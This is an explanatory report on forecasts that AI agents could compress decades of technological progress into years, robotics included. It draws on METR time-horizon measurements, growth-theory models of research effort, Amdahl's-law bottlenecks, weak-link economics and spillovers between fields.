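# How AI agents might accelerate technological change, including in robotics

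## What the claim says and how it can be measured

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a simulator or a robot, and acting on the results. Some researchers and company leaders expect agents that do science and engineering to speed up technological change as a whole, so that changes that would normally take decades happen within years. That forecast is harder to apply to robotics, because the programs that control robots can improve quickly while motors, physical tests and factories improve more slowly.

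The strongest published form of the forecast is "a century in a decade". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), asks the reader to imagine every technology the world would have by 2125 at the pace of the last hundred years arriving within ten years instead. If the past century had been compressed in the same way, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have happened in late 1925, and people would have reached the moon by mid-1929. Forethought, the nonprofit that published the paper, says more briefly in *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* that AI may soon match human scientists and that many new technologies could then arrive in quick succession.

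The ten years start when AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and possibly well within one. They calculate that research effort (human and AI work on new ideas, adjusted for quality) would then grow fast enough to make a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, unless governments and companies agree to slow AI down. The figure is an average over all technology. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would advance faster, while particle physics and drug development would lag because their experiments are slow or expensive. A century of progress could therefore happen without any advance in medicine, so the measurement depends heavily on how one weighs new theorems against new drugs.

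Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made an earlier and narrower version of the claim in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he describes as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. It would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and could work alone for days or weeks and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

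Amodei's argument depends on a small number of discoveries. He estimates that roughly one major tool or technique a year, such as gene editing with CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and he thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He points out that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but another 25 years passed before anyone realized it could edit genes. Amodei, an experienced biologist, says these are guesses. He stops near a factor of ten because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones. He mentions robotics and manufacturing only in a list of promising subjects that the essay doesn't cover. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply a similar factor to technology in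 general.

### Three mechanisms

The claim joins three mechanisms, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

AI agents can add to research effort. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, whereas a human researcher takes decades to raise and educate. An advance in one field can also cause a gain in another, which is called a spillover. For example, better machine learning gives robots better control programs. Finally, robots can expand physical production. In the most ambitious version of this claim, the "industrial explosion", automated factories build more robots and more factories at an increasing rate.

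Each mechanism could strengthen the other two. More research effort yields more discoveries that can spill over. Agents could also design robots and direct the people who build them. Spillovers could make agents and robots cheaper and more capable, so more of them would be put to work. Robots could run laboratory experiments and build the power plants and chip factories that more agents would need. Such a process, whose output increases its later input, is called a feedback loop.

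MacAskill and Moorhouse identify control (teaching robots to move as flexibly as people) and cost as the two obstacles to the loop in robotics. Agents can help directly with control because it depends largely on better algorithms. Cost depends more on manufacturing robots in large numbers.

### What an AI agent does

An agent is a trained model, usually a large language model, combined with a program called a scaffold that gives the model tools and manages the exchange of commands and results. The evaluation nonprofit METR sets up agents this way for testing, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

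An engineer who wants a robot arm to lift metal brackets out of a bin might give the job to a coding agent, which works mainly by writing, running and revising code. The agent has to produce a program that picks up brackets without dropping them, and it can test the program in a simulator of the arm. It reads the manual for the arm's software, looks at some sample camera images and writes a first version. In the simulator, the gripper misses the bracket. The agent finds from the log that the program took the bracket's position from the camera without converting it into the arm's coordinates, so it adds the conversion and runs the test again. Now the arm lifts the brackets that lie flat but drops the ones that lean against the side of the bin. The agent changes the angle at which the gripper approaches, then keeps testing and revising until the program passes or the budget runs out. Roboticists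 call the result a robot policy, a program or trained model that turns sensor readings into movements.

The agent can work alone here because the simulator test immediately shows whether the gripper dropped the bracket, so nobody has to judge the result. If the engineer had asked which kind of gripper the company should develop next, no single simulator run would have been enough to decide.

### What the best agents can do in December 2026

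The best agents can finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person about a week, if a computer can check the result. They are much less reliable when the work requires judgment or knowledge of a particular organisation.

The figure of a week comes from METR's time-horizon measurements. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with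 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements this November with far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is rough. Agents have gone well beyond it on some projects with very exact specifications. By early 2026 they had written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, which would have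 taken a person weeks or months, according to a METR staff member's account in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

Results on judgment are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

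Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap between test tasks and ordinary work by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. In Faisal's account of the same comparison, the real-work horizons were about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Naam's ratios are approximate because they compare real work with reconstructed estimates, not with METR's direct measurements of the same models. Shorter horizons in real work are unsurprising, however. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR likens its horizons to the work of a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, while most real jobs draw on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

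Research needs both kinds of ability. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

### Four levels at which to measure a speed-up

A speed-up is the time something took before divided by the time it takes with AI. To interpret it, one needs to know what was timed and what "before" refers to. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 on one task, relative to people who already had a strong AI model. It does not measure the speed-up over people working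 unaided, or how fast AI research as a whole is moving.

Speed-ups can occur at four levels:

| Level | What to measure | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Time to complete one piece of work | Writing a program that grasps brackets |
| Project | Time from the order to a finished result | Delivering a working robot cell, meaning an arm with its tools, sensors and safety equipment |
| Field | Time to reach a given advance in what is possible | Robots learning to handle objects that they could not handle before |
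| Use | Time until a technology is at work on a given scale | Robots picking goods in warehouses |

A faster task need not mean a much faster project. The grasping program is only one part of the robot cell, and someone also has to order the arm, build the mounts and the safety fence, test the gripper on real, oily brackets, and train the operators. If a share *p* of a project's time goes into work that AI makes *s* times faster, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding takes half the project's time (*p* = 0.5), making it ten times faster makes the project about 1.8 times faster, and making it instant makes the project twice as fast.

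Thomas Kwa applies this reasoning to software in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about AI use at Anthropic. He argues that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and used to take half the time, faster coding can at most double output. Not all of his colleagues at METR accept his model, and the bottleneck may not be strict. In the robot cell, for instance, plentiful code might shorten the physical work too, by allowing more simulation to replace some of the trials with real brackets.

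Faster projects don't necessarily advance the field. An installation company that delivers robot cells in half the time may be using grasping methods that every competitor already knows. Progress in manipulation means robots doing something new, like folding cloth or untangling cables, and that takes ideas, failed attempts and many trials on real objects. Some of those trials have to happen one after another because each depends on the last, which Amodei lists among the limits that even very powerful AI would face. But a gain in one project can also lead to larger gains across the field. A good technique, once published, can help every laboratory that works on manipulation, and cheap agents may let people try projects that nobody would have paid for otherwise.

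Cost, manufacturing and regulation can keep an advance in robotics research from reaching warehouses. A robot that can pick any item off a shelf still has to cost less than the alternative. Someone has to manufacture it in quantity, and the warehouse may need new shelving and a new safety assessment before the robot can start. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as working technologies that have had far less effect than they could have had, because of regulation or what he considers misplaced fear. He expects medicine to fare better because approved drugs generally reach patients.

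The forecast of "a century in a decade" is about the average rate of progress across all fields. Many of Amodei's predictions also depend on whether advances are put to use. For example, most cancer would end only if treatments reached patients.

Different kinds of evidence apply to different levels. Controlled trials of people working with AI mostly measure tasks, because a trial has to finish within hours or weeks. Most experiments in which AI programs a robot also measure tasks, though those in which agents carry out robotics research can extend to a small project. Company records cover tasks and projects. Case reports from laboratories, chip design and drug development describe whole projects, but often there is no comparable project done without AI. Evidence on the pace of a field comes from growth theory, which calculates a rate from assumptions about research effort, and from studies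 of how advances in one field affect others. Production and adoption data show what is in use. Surveys and forecasts can cover any of the four levels, but they report people's estimates.

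## Theory: how much faster research could go, and what would hold it back

The forecast of a century in a decade rests on growth theory, the branch of economics that relates technological progress to the amount of research people do. Its standard equation is short enough to work through by hand:

*g* = θ · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology and *g* is its growth rate. Economists usually measure *A* by how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and equipment. *R* is research effort, and θ is a constant for how productive research is in general. The exponents λ and β describe diminishing returns.

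The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the loss from working in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make technology grow twice as fast. But some researchers duplicate each other's work, so λ is probably below 1. At 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a hundred times the effort makes progress only about 32 times faster. Nobody knows the exact value. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that it is above 0.5, as well as a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent loss to a fall in researchers' average ability as more people enter research. Copies of an AI model wouldn't get less able as their number grew, which would put λ closer to 1. But they may be more likely than people to duplicate each other's work, which would lower λ.

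The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find. When β is above 0, the same research effort produces slower growth as technology advances, presumably because people find the easy ideas first. The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper found that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, yet technology did not grow any faster. That implies a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, or 2.4 if λ is 0.75. With either pair of values, each time technology doubles, it takes roughly nine times the research effort to keep growth at the same rate. According to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, Bloom and his colleagues found that it now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

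### Replaying a century in ten years

Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year for a century. With continuous compounding, it ends about 55 times as large as it began. Technology advances at a steady rate because the extra effort just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Now suppose researchers have to make the same advances in ten years. At each stage *A* is the same as it was on the slow path, so ideas are just as hard to find, and the tenfold increase in *g* has to come entirely from *R*^λ. If λ is 1, researchers need ten times as much effort at every stage as on the slow path, so they start at 10 times the original effort and finish at 10 × 55, or 550 times. If λ is 0.5, they need a hundred times as much at every stage, because the square root of 100 is 10, so they start at 100 times the original effort and finish at about 5,500 times.

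The exponent β doesn't appear in this calculation because its effect is already in the 55, which is how much effort had to grow to keep technology advancing for a century. The forecast therefore already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which people sometimes raise as an objection to it. The objection only works if ideas get harder to find faster than they have so far.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do the same calculation with λ at 0.75, which gives a starting jump of about 21.5 times. They conclude that research effort has to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. That figure is a little low because they compound 40% growth annually, which multiplies effort by 29 over ten years. Continuous compounding multiplies it by 55 and raises the requirement to about 1,200-fold. The difference hardly matters to their argument, and they use a round 1,000 later in the paper.

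### Where the extra research effort would come from

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year at most, so nearly all of a thousandfold increase in research effort would have to come from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. In early 2025 they estimated that the number of chips available to run AI models was growing 2.5-fold a year, and that the amount of work of a given quality each chip could do was growing about tenfold a year. Together these would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year.

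Their conservative case is much slower. It begins when AI matches all human researchers combined. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing by then for lack of electric power, and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Better algorithms multiply AI research effort by 2.5 each year and additional chips double it, so it grows fivefold a year, or roughly ten million times in a decade. They put this into the ideas equation and find that technology ends the decade at around 50 times its starting level. At the ordinary pace of 1.25% a year, that increase would take more than 300 years. In their aggressive case, where AI does improve itself, research effort grows about a hundred trillion times.

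A requirement of about a thousand and a supply of ten million leave a lot of room for error. That room is easy to calculate, because in the ideas equation the technology that researchers reach depends only on the running total of *R*^λ. The table starts from the conservative case and changes one assumption at a time. With no changes, the result is about 280 years, slightly less than MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure, because the table uses a continuous-time solution of the equation.

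| Assumption | Years of ordinary progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| Conservative case: effort grows 5-fold a year, λ = 0.75 | 280 |
| More loss from parallel work: λ = 0.5 | 220 |
| Effort only doubles each year | 80 |
| Physical work is 30% of research, and thinking can replace it fairly well | 170 |
| Physical work is 30% of research, and thinking replaces it poorly | 20 |

In the last two rows, the physical side of research (laboratories, equipment and the people who run tests) keeps growing by 4% a year. These rows differ only in how easily more thinking can make up for a shortage of tests, yet one gives almost two centuries of progress and the other two decades. The forecast therefore depends much more on that assumption than on λ or on whether AI research effort grows fivefold or threefold a year.

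MacAskill and Moorhouse take physical work into account. They note that labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and everything else 0.3. To allow for physical limits, they raise the required growth in AI effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below 10-million-fold. But in their formula, thinking can replace physical work without limit, as in the fourth row, so enough thinking could produce any amount of progress even if a laboratory never got new equipment.

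There are two other weak points. Bloom and his colleagues estimated their exponents from a period in which research effort grew by a factor of a few dozen at most, but the conservative case applies them to growth by a factor of ten million. The starting condition is also hard to meet, because it requires agents to decide what to work on, and today's agents are still weak at that. If people still have to choose the questions, the thinking part of research will have a shortage too.

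### Amdahl's law and the slow steps

The formula from the robot-cell example is Amdahl's law, which applies when only part of the work in a project gets faster. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer has limited value if part of a program has to run in sequence.

Suppose thinking and coding take 60% of a research project's time and physical tests take the other 40%. If AI makes the thinking and coding 20 times faster, they take 3% of the project's original time, and the whole project goes 2.3 times faster. Even if they took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times faster, because the tests would take as long as before. Speeding up the thinking and coding further, even a thousandfold, therefore adds little.

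Amdahl's law is one case of a general formula that economists use for combining inputs. If *C* is the amount of thinking, *P* is the amount of physical work, and *a* is thinking's share, then total research effort is

*R* = (*a* · *C*^ρ + (1 − *a*) · *P*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. If *C* and *P* both start at 1, *a* is 0.6, and *C* rises to 20, then with ρ at −1 the formula gives 1 / (0.6/20 + 0.4), or about 2.3, as in Amdahl's law. Other values of ρ give very different answers. Economists usually express ρ as the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ), which is high when the inputs replace each other easily and zero when they can't replace each other at all.

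| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 20 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 12.4 | No limit |
| 1 (MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula) | 6.0 | No limit |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |

Whenever the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to what thinking alone can do, and it is usually low. This is the general form of the bottleneck objection, and it applies even if AI becomes as capable as the forecasters expect.

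Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives some evidence on where real research falls in this table. He uses estimates that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In every field the elasticity was below 1, and in the median field it was about 0.5, the value in Amdahl's law. But Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it from differences between the people on research teams. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, which is plausible, but nobody has yet varied the amount of AI in many fields and measured the effect. He also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert the large matrix behind a single economics regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but that economists have not come to understand the economy nearly that much faster.

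Jones's model gives a higher limit than Amdahl's law because a laboratory can spend the money it saves. If thinking takes up 60% of the budget and becomes free, the laboratory can put all of its money into tests, two and a half times as much as before. That raises the limit from 2.5 to 6.25. The extra money helps only if it can buy more of the slow step, as when a manufacturer buys more test rigs. It can't make a two-year wear test finish in a month.

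He then calculates what would make progress ten times faster. In his example, people do half of the tasks in research, and machines of all kinds do the rest and account for a third of the spending. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold speed-up is impossible unless AI takes over roughly half of the tasks that people still do, however capable it is. If it takes over 60% of them, machines have to become about 100 times more productive at the tasks they perform, but if it takes over 80%, about 10 times is enough. If it takes over just a quarter, even infinitely productive machines make progress only 4 times faster. AI that does most of the work moderately well is thus better than AI that does a few parts of it superbly. These gains are all immediate, and they shrink over time as ideas get harder to find.

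Jones expects much the same split between fields as MacAskill and Moorhouse. Research could speed up enormously in mathematics and software, but perhaps only modestly in particle physics and drug development. Robotics combines software work with physical tests, such as checking whether a joint lasts a million movements.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that the slowest field doesn't set the overall pace, because their forecast is about an average. Jones argues that the economy has bottlenecks too. People need food, housing, transport and health care together, and huge advances in one don't make up for a standstill in another, so slow-moving fields count for more than a simple average suggests. He calls this a "double bottleneck", first within each research field and then between the products of different fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this, noting in a footnote that a sector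 can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive. Both sides can be right, because MacAskill and Moorhouse are counting advances, while Jones is counting what those advances are worth to people. Neither calculation includes the possibility that an advance in one field may ease a bottleneck in another.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists who apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy call the slow steps "weak links". Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as a continuation of automation, in which machines take over one task after another in producing goods and finding ideas. In their model, the tasks that machines can't do may hold growth down even when machines do nearly everything else. But growth can become explosive, speeding up without limit,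 if AI takes over every task in both producing goods and finding ideas.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate the size of this effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which means that the least productive tasks strongly limit total output. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and in their model making it free and unlimited would raise total output by less than 2%. If AI did all the thinking that people now do at work, which they put at a third of output, and did it with infinite productivity, output would rise by just under a fifth. These are one-time gains with the number of automated tasks held fixed, so they are a poor guide to long-run growth. But they are evidence against the idea that infinitely good software must make an economy infinitely rich.

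The two economists also studied US business since 1950 and found that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines therefore mattered mainly because people kept finding new tasks for them. One weakness is that the estimates of which tasks were automated, and when, came from ChatGPT. If tasks were automated at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

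Jones and Tonetti simulate two future paths in which automation produces ideas and the ideas produce more automation, so growth speeds up. On the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. On the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is impossible, but the model has no limit on growth once the weak links are gone.) The second path starts at 4.2% growth, about double the actual rate, so it isn't a forecast from today's economy. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are still changing. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) had growth reaching 13% on the second path. He summed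 up the results by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly".

History gives this view some support. In an essay with the same title, Charles Jones points out that US growth has been stable at about 2% a year for 150 years. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, quotes his point that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all changed daily life, and many of them automated parts of research, but none changed the long-run growth rate. Jones allows that growth might have slowed without them, in which case AI might be the next invention that keeps it at 2%.

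The history is less informative about AI that can do nearly everything, since no earlier invention came close. Computers, for example, took over arithmetic and left people to do the rest. Jones himself thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the whole dispute to weak links, which economists see as a serious constraint on growth.

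### Ways around the bottleneck

People who expect a large speed-up have four main replies to the bottleneck argument: AI could choose better experiments, replace many of them with simulations, run more of them at once, and eventually take over the slow steps itself. In the project where tests take 40% of the time, a tenfold speed-up would mean fitting all the work into 10% of the original time. Thinking and coding, at 20 times their old speed, would take 3%. That leaves 7% for tests, so these changes would have to cut testing time by more than four fifths.

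**Better choice of experiments.** MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the only bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on planning the best ones and analysing the results. Researchers could also get more out of old data. For this alone to be enough, more than four in five of today's experiments would have to be avoidable, meaning that someone who thought hard enough would have known the result in advance or seen that it didn't matter.

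AI can probably speed up research greatly in some fields but not in others. The best example of a large gain is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to determine as many structures as AlphaFold predicted in one. But AlphaFold had a large body of measured structures to learn from, and Benjamin Jones points out that it has not sped up drug design as a whole very much, since a protein's shape is only one of the things a drug designer needs to know. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat AI as a better way to search through combinations, such as possible molecules. They expect the gains to vary by field, and their examples include biology, which is rich in data, and physics, where surprising results are scarce. They also find that AI helps strongly with design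 but more subtly with coming up with questions. In robotics, choosing between a thousand gripper shapes is the kind of problem that suits AI, but finding out why a robot drops one cable in fifty may still require testing it on more cables.

**Simulation.** A simulator can test a robot policy thousands of times in the time one physical trial takes. MacAskill and Moorhouse list robotics among the fields where good simulations could often replace experiments, along with materials science and parts of biology. If simulation replaced half of the physical tests in the example, the remaining tests would take 20% of the project's original time, and the project would go 4.3 times faster instead of 2.3.

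To get to ten times, the simulator has to model the properties that matter accurately enough to replace more than four fifths of the tests. If it gets the friction of an oily surface wrong, for example, an engineer learns little from a policy that works in simulation, and finding the right friction requires measuring real surfaces. So simulation helps most where people already understand the physics and the hard part is finding a good design, and least where they are still trying to learn the physics. AI could improve the simulators, but it would need physical measurements to do so.

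**Many tests in parallel.** A laboratory with six robot arms instead of one can finish a batch of independent tests in a sixth of the time. This takes money, equipment and people or robots to look after it. Benjamin Jones's limit of 6.25, compared with Amdahl's 2.5, comes from this kind of spending. Running tests in parallel also works only if they don't depend on each other. An engineer can try six grippers at once but can't test an improved version of a gripper before learning what was wrong with the original.

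MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this problem in a footnote, using a different equation in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of research effort. The reasoning is that researchers first do the work that can be done in parallel, so as effort increases, more of the remaining work has to be done in sequence. Even if ideas don't get any harder to find, ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster. If effort climbs steadily to that level over a decade, the average speed-up is about 7, which gives 70 years of progress rather than 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that with this equation the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. This is a considerable concession, because a single change in how parallel work pays off reduces their conservative estimate from 300 years to below 100.

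None of these replies has to succeed completely, since the savings multiply. Suppose that better planning makes half of the tests unnecessary, simulation replaces half of the rest, and running the remaining tests two at a time halves their duration. The tests then take 5% of the original project time instead of 40%, and the whole project goes 12.5 times faster. Although no single step seems extravagant, multiplying the savings is optimistic because the tests that a good planner can skip are often the same ones that a simulator could have replaced. The last few tests are also likely to be the slow, surprising or legally required ones.

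**AI that automates the slow steps in turn** would do the most to remove the limit. Amdahl's law treats the slow share of the work as fixed, but people have a strong incentive to speed up whatever is slowest, and AI can help them do it. Once AI has sped up the thinking, a robot that can run laboratory tests becomes very valuable. When that robot exists, the slow step becomes something else, such as delivering parts, and someone automates that next. Jones and Tonetti's simulations include this process, and growth accelerates on their paths only because of it.

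How much automation speeds up growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If 5% of tasks always need people and machines become infinitely good at the other 95%, automation raises output about 3.6-fold in Jones and Tonetti's model, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. On Jones and Tonetti's slower path, the two futures look almost identical for several decades, so we can't tell from past data which one is coming.

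Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones and Tonetti, accepts their model but disputes the dates. The post argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, so the key date is when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while Jones and Tonetti's slower path implies the robots will arrive in the 2040s or later. The post cites METR's time horizons and claims that the same trend will carry over from thinking to physical tasks. This is the weakest part of the argument, since nearly all of METR's tasks are done on a computer. The post also contends that robot software mostly needs more data and computing power, and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. Even on this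 optimistic account, other limits such as energy remain after 2030.

Robots that could run most physical tests would speed up robotics research, but engineers first have to develop those robots using today's slow tests, and then build many of them. In the last row of the first table, thinking is a poor substitute for physical work, which makes up 30% of research. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would then require the capacity for physical tests to jump about 6.5-fold at the start and reach around 350 times its original level by the end, even with unlimited AI researchers. Simulation and better planning would reduce the increase needed, but the rest would require building more laboratories, test equipment and robots.

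## Theory: whether advances in one field speed up others

The ideas equation treats technology as a single quantity, so it can't show whether better AI software would speed up work on robot motors, or whether better robots would help AI. To study this, economists have modelled invention as combining existing ideas and mapped which fields build on which. Most of their data comes from patents.

### Recombinant growth

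The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a 10% increase in ideas, from 100 to 110, raises the number of pairs by 21%, from 4,950 to 5,995. Any pair that works becomes a new idea that people can combine with all the others, as they later did with the light bulb in desk lamps and headlights.

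The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a numerical example of this process. It starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are useful. Testing every pair yields 49 new ideas, and testing the pairs that these make possible yields another 61. Growth looks steady for several rounds, but then the number of untested pairs jumps from 1.6 million in the fifth round to 153 million in the sixth. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US output of 2020 would pay for 21 million tests, more than enough for the fifth round but only about a seventh of the sixth. From then on, more ideas don't speed up progress, which depends on how many tests the economy can afford.

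This limit was Weitzman's main conclusion, though it gets less attention than the rapid growth in possible pairs of ideas. He wrote that growth ultimately depends on our "ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

AI agents can increase that ability. Suppose an engineer wonders whether an image-recognition model from medicine could help a robot spot damaged fruit. Somebody has to read about the model, adapt the code, collect pictures of fruit and test the combination. An agent can do the reading and coding in hours, so the laboratory can try many more pairings, though trials on real fruit remain the slow step.

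Another question is whether people or machines can find the good combinations among so many. If an invention can combine any number of components, 266 ideas already allow about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl built a model in 2018 in which researchers get worse at searching as the possibilities multiply, and they argued that AI can only postpone the problem. That is true of exhaustive search, but inventors don't try every combination. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that useless combinations never occur to an inventor. AI could speed up invention for a long time by getting better at ignoring them. In the 2018 model, AI also helps by finding relevant knowledge from other fields, and that benefit doesn't run out.

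Even perfect selection might not make growth explode. Charles Jones published a model in 2021 in which each combination has a randomly drawn productivity. If productivity follows a bell curve centred on zero, an inventor who starts from zero needs two tries on average to find an improvement. At a productivity of 1 it takes about six tries, and at 5 it takes more than three million. In Jones's model, this growing difficulty cancels out the growing number of combinations, so technology advances at a steady rate, much as it has for a century. The model assumes that people can sort through the combinations with no effort. If Jones is right, AI that makes sorting almost effortless may be necessary just to keep progress steady in the long run, although its introduction could still bring a temporary burst of faster progress.

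### When two fields help each other

In models of innovation networks, each field has its own version of the ideas equation. A field's progress depends on its own research effort, how hard its remaining problems are, and how far other fields have advanced. The smallest network has two fields, in this case AI software and robot hardware.

Suppose a 10% advance in software lets hardware engineers get 5% further than they otherwise would, perhaps by simulating more designs. Suppose also that a 10% advance in hardware takes software 4% further, perhaps because better robots collect training data more cheaply. The table shows how the effects of a 10% breakthrough in software pass back and forth between the two fields, first with these spillovers and then with spillovers of 15% and 8% instead of 5% and 4%.

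| Step | Weak spillovers | Strong spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough in software | 10% | 10% |
| Resulting gain in hardware | 5% | 15% |
| Further gain in software | 2% | 12% |
| Further gain in hardware | 1% | 18% |
| Further gain in software | 0.4% | 14.4% |

Whether the gains die out or grow depends on the product of the two spillovers. If the product is below 1, each trip around the loop adds less than the last. With spillovers of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the product is 0.2, and software ends up about 12.5% better instead of 10%. If the product is above 1, as with spillovers of 1.5 and 0.8, each trip adds more than the last. If either spillover is zero, there is no loop.

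The same condition follows from the equations. Let *S* be the level of AI software and *H* the level of robot hardware. If the number of researchers stays constant, their growth rates are

*g*_S = θ_S · *S*^(−β_S) · *H*^*b* and *g*_H = θ_H · *H*^(−β_H) · *S*^*a*

The exponent *a* measures how strongly software speeds up hardware research, and *b* measures the reverse. A 1% advance in software lets hardware advance by *a*/β_H percent before its progress slows to the old pace. The loop therefore compounds when *a* · *b* is greater than β_S · β_H. Otherwise progress in both fields gradually slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

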